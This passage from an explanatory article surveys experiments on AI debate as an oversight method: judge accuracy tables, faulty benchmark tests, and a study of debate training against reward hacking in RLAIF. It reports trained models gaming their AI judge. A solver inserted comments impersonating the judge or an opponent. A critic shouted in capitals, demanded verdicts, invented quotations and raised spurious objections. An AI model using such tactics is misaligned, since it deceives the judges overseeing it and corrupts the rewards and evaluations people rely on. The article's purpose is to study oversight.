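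Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tests what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The figures on checking also cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can check a claim superficially and still accept the critic's conclusion. The stronger Qwen judge appeared to test the critic's claims in nearly all of its correct verdicts, yet a wrong critic still misled it more often than not.

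Telling a judge to check isn't enough either. The judge's original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test. In a sample of rounds where the judge wrongly overruled two debaters who agreed with each other, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions and also tried a judge as strong as the debaters. The scores are for code written by Qwen3.5-122B.

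| Judge | Instructions | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sceptical | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Sceptical | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Debate's lead over consultancy shrinks from 14 points in the first row to an insignificant 2 in the last, because judges without a critic improve while scores with a critique barely change. With a good critique, the weaker judge did as well as the stronger one. That is the hoped-for result if debate makes up for a judge's lack of ability, but it also means that the critic's quality limits how well the judge can do. The simpler instructions didn't help every model. They lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it more often gave its verdict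 in an unreadable format.

Measuring a judge's accuracy also requires a reliable way to tell which solutions are correct. In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The group traced this to faulty tasks and tests. For example, one task asks for a series whose length is the number of days in a date range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge accepted them, but the official test required nine. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

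### Training against a judge that sees everything

These results all come from models that were not trained to debate. Training makes the judge's task harder, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge will learn whatever works, including tricks. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, tested whether an opponent prevents it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the rewards.

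The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw the problem, Alice's written solution and Bob's critique, and voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. If six of the votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In a second version, used for comparison, Alice faced the judge without Bob. The team used the true answers only to measure the results in these two versions, but a third version rewarded Alice directly for being right.

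Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when she trained alone with the judge, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell without Bob even as the judge's approval kept rising, but it stayed near its peak with Bob. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training on a task without known answers.

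The judge had the same access to the problem and solution throughout, but without Bob it examined them less and less closely as training went on. Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the course of training. In the debates with Bob, the judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

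Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. The team reports that he used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against her. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed, so the team had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The researchers think that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players. They also acknowledge that a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

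A further test separated finding an error from getting the judge to accept it. When the team gave Bob a fixed set of solutions and rewarded him according to the true answers, he learned to classify the solutions accurately. When his reward instead depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The team suspects this was because the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback was too noisy.

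Part of the difficulty is that the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, which can be right even if a step is wrong. In cross-examination, one faulty step settles the dispute. Here, even if Bob exposes a bad step, the judge still has to work out the answer for itself, so Bob's help saves it much less work. Elasky and colleagues had the same problem in trial debates on mathematics, where models often reached correct answers through steps that made no sense.

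The team lists other limits. It tested only mathematics, where answers are clear-cut, and persuasive nonsense may be harder to detect in questions of value or taste. The judge and the debaters were similar models, so their relationship may not resemble that between people and a far more capable AI. Both sides must also try to win, as in the proofs. The team doesn't mind if Bob exaggerates or lies, since developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training.

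### Why the results differ

Debate helped judges with full access only a little in 2024, but it helped them a good deal in some of the 2026 experiments. Better models may be one reason, but the designs also differed. In 2024, the judge chose between two answers, and one debater had to argue for the wrong one. In the May experiments, the judge assessed a worked solution, and the critic could agree with it. The commenter who questioned the score said this is closer to a grading aid than to a debate between opponents. It tests whether judges benefit from having things pointed out to them, but not whether they can resist a critic that tries to mislead them.

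How the judges work may matter as much. By default, the 2024 judges gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning. Letting them reason first made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then ignored the debaters' better reasoning. The successful judges in May nearly always worked through the solution. The 2024 researchers suggest training models to judge debates, but in the image experiments, training the judge removed most of debate's lead over consultancy.

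The studies also disagree about whether replies help. In the May experiments, nothing after the first critique changed the verdicts much. In the August study, a reply from Alice made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the team weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the reply, Alice became nearly as accurate as she did in two-turn debates with the normal judge. Training could explain the difference. With the weakened judge, Bob had learned to invent quotations and claim that Alice had misread the problem, so she had something to correct, while the critics in May had no such training.

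The August paper contrasts its result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The August team notes that the starting model had already nearly mastered the problems, and thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. When few solutions are wrong, the critic has few real errors to point to and can win mainly by inventing them.

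Although the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also had no text hidden from the judges, its mixed results don't belong with the results of these experiments. An opponent could tell the judges what to doubt, but the judges had no program to trace or source to open.
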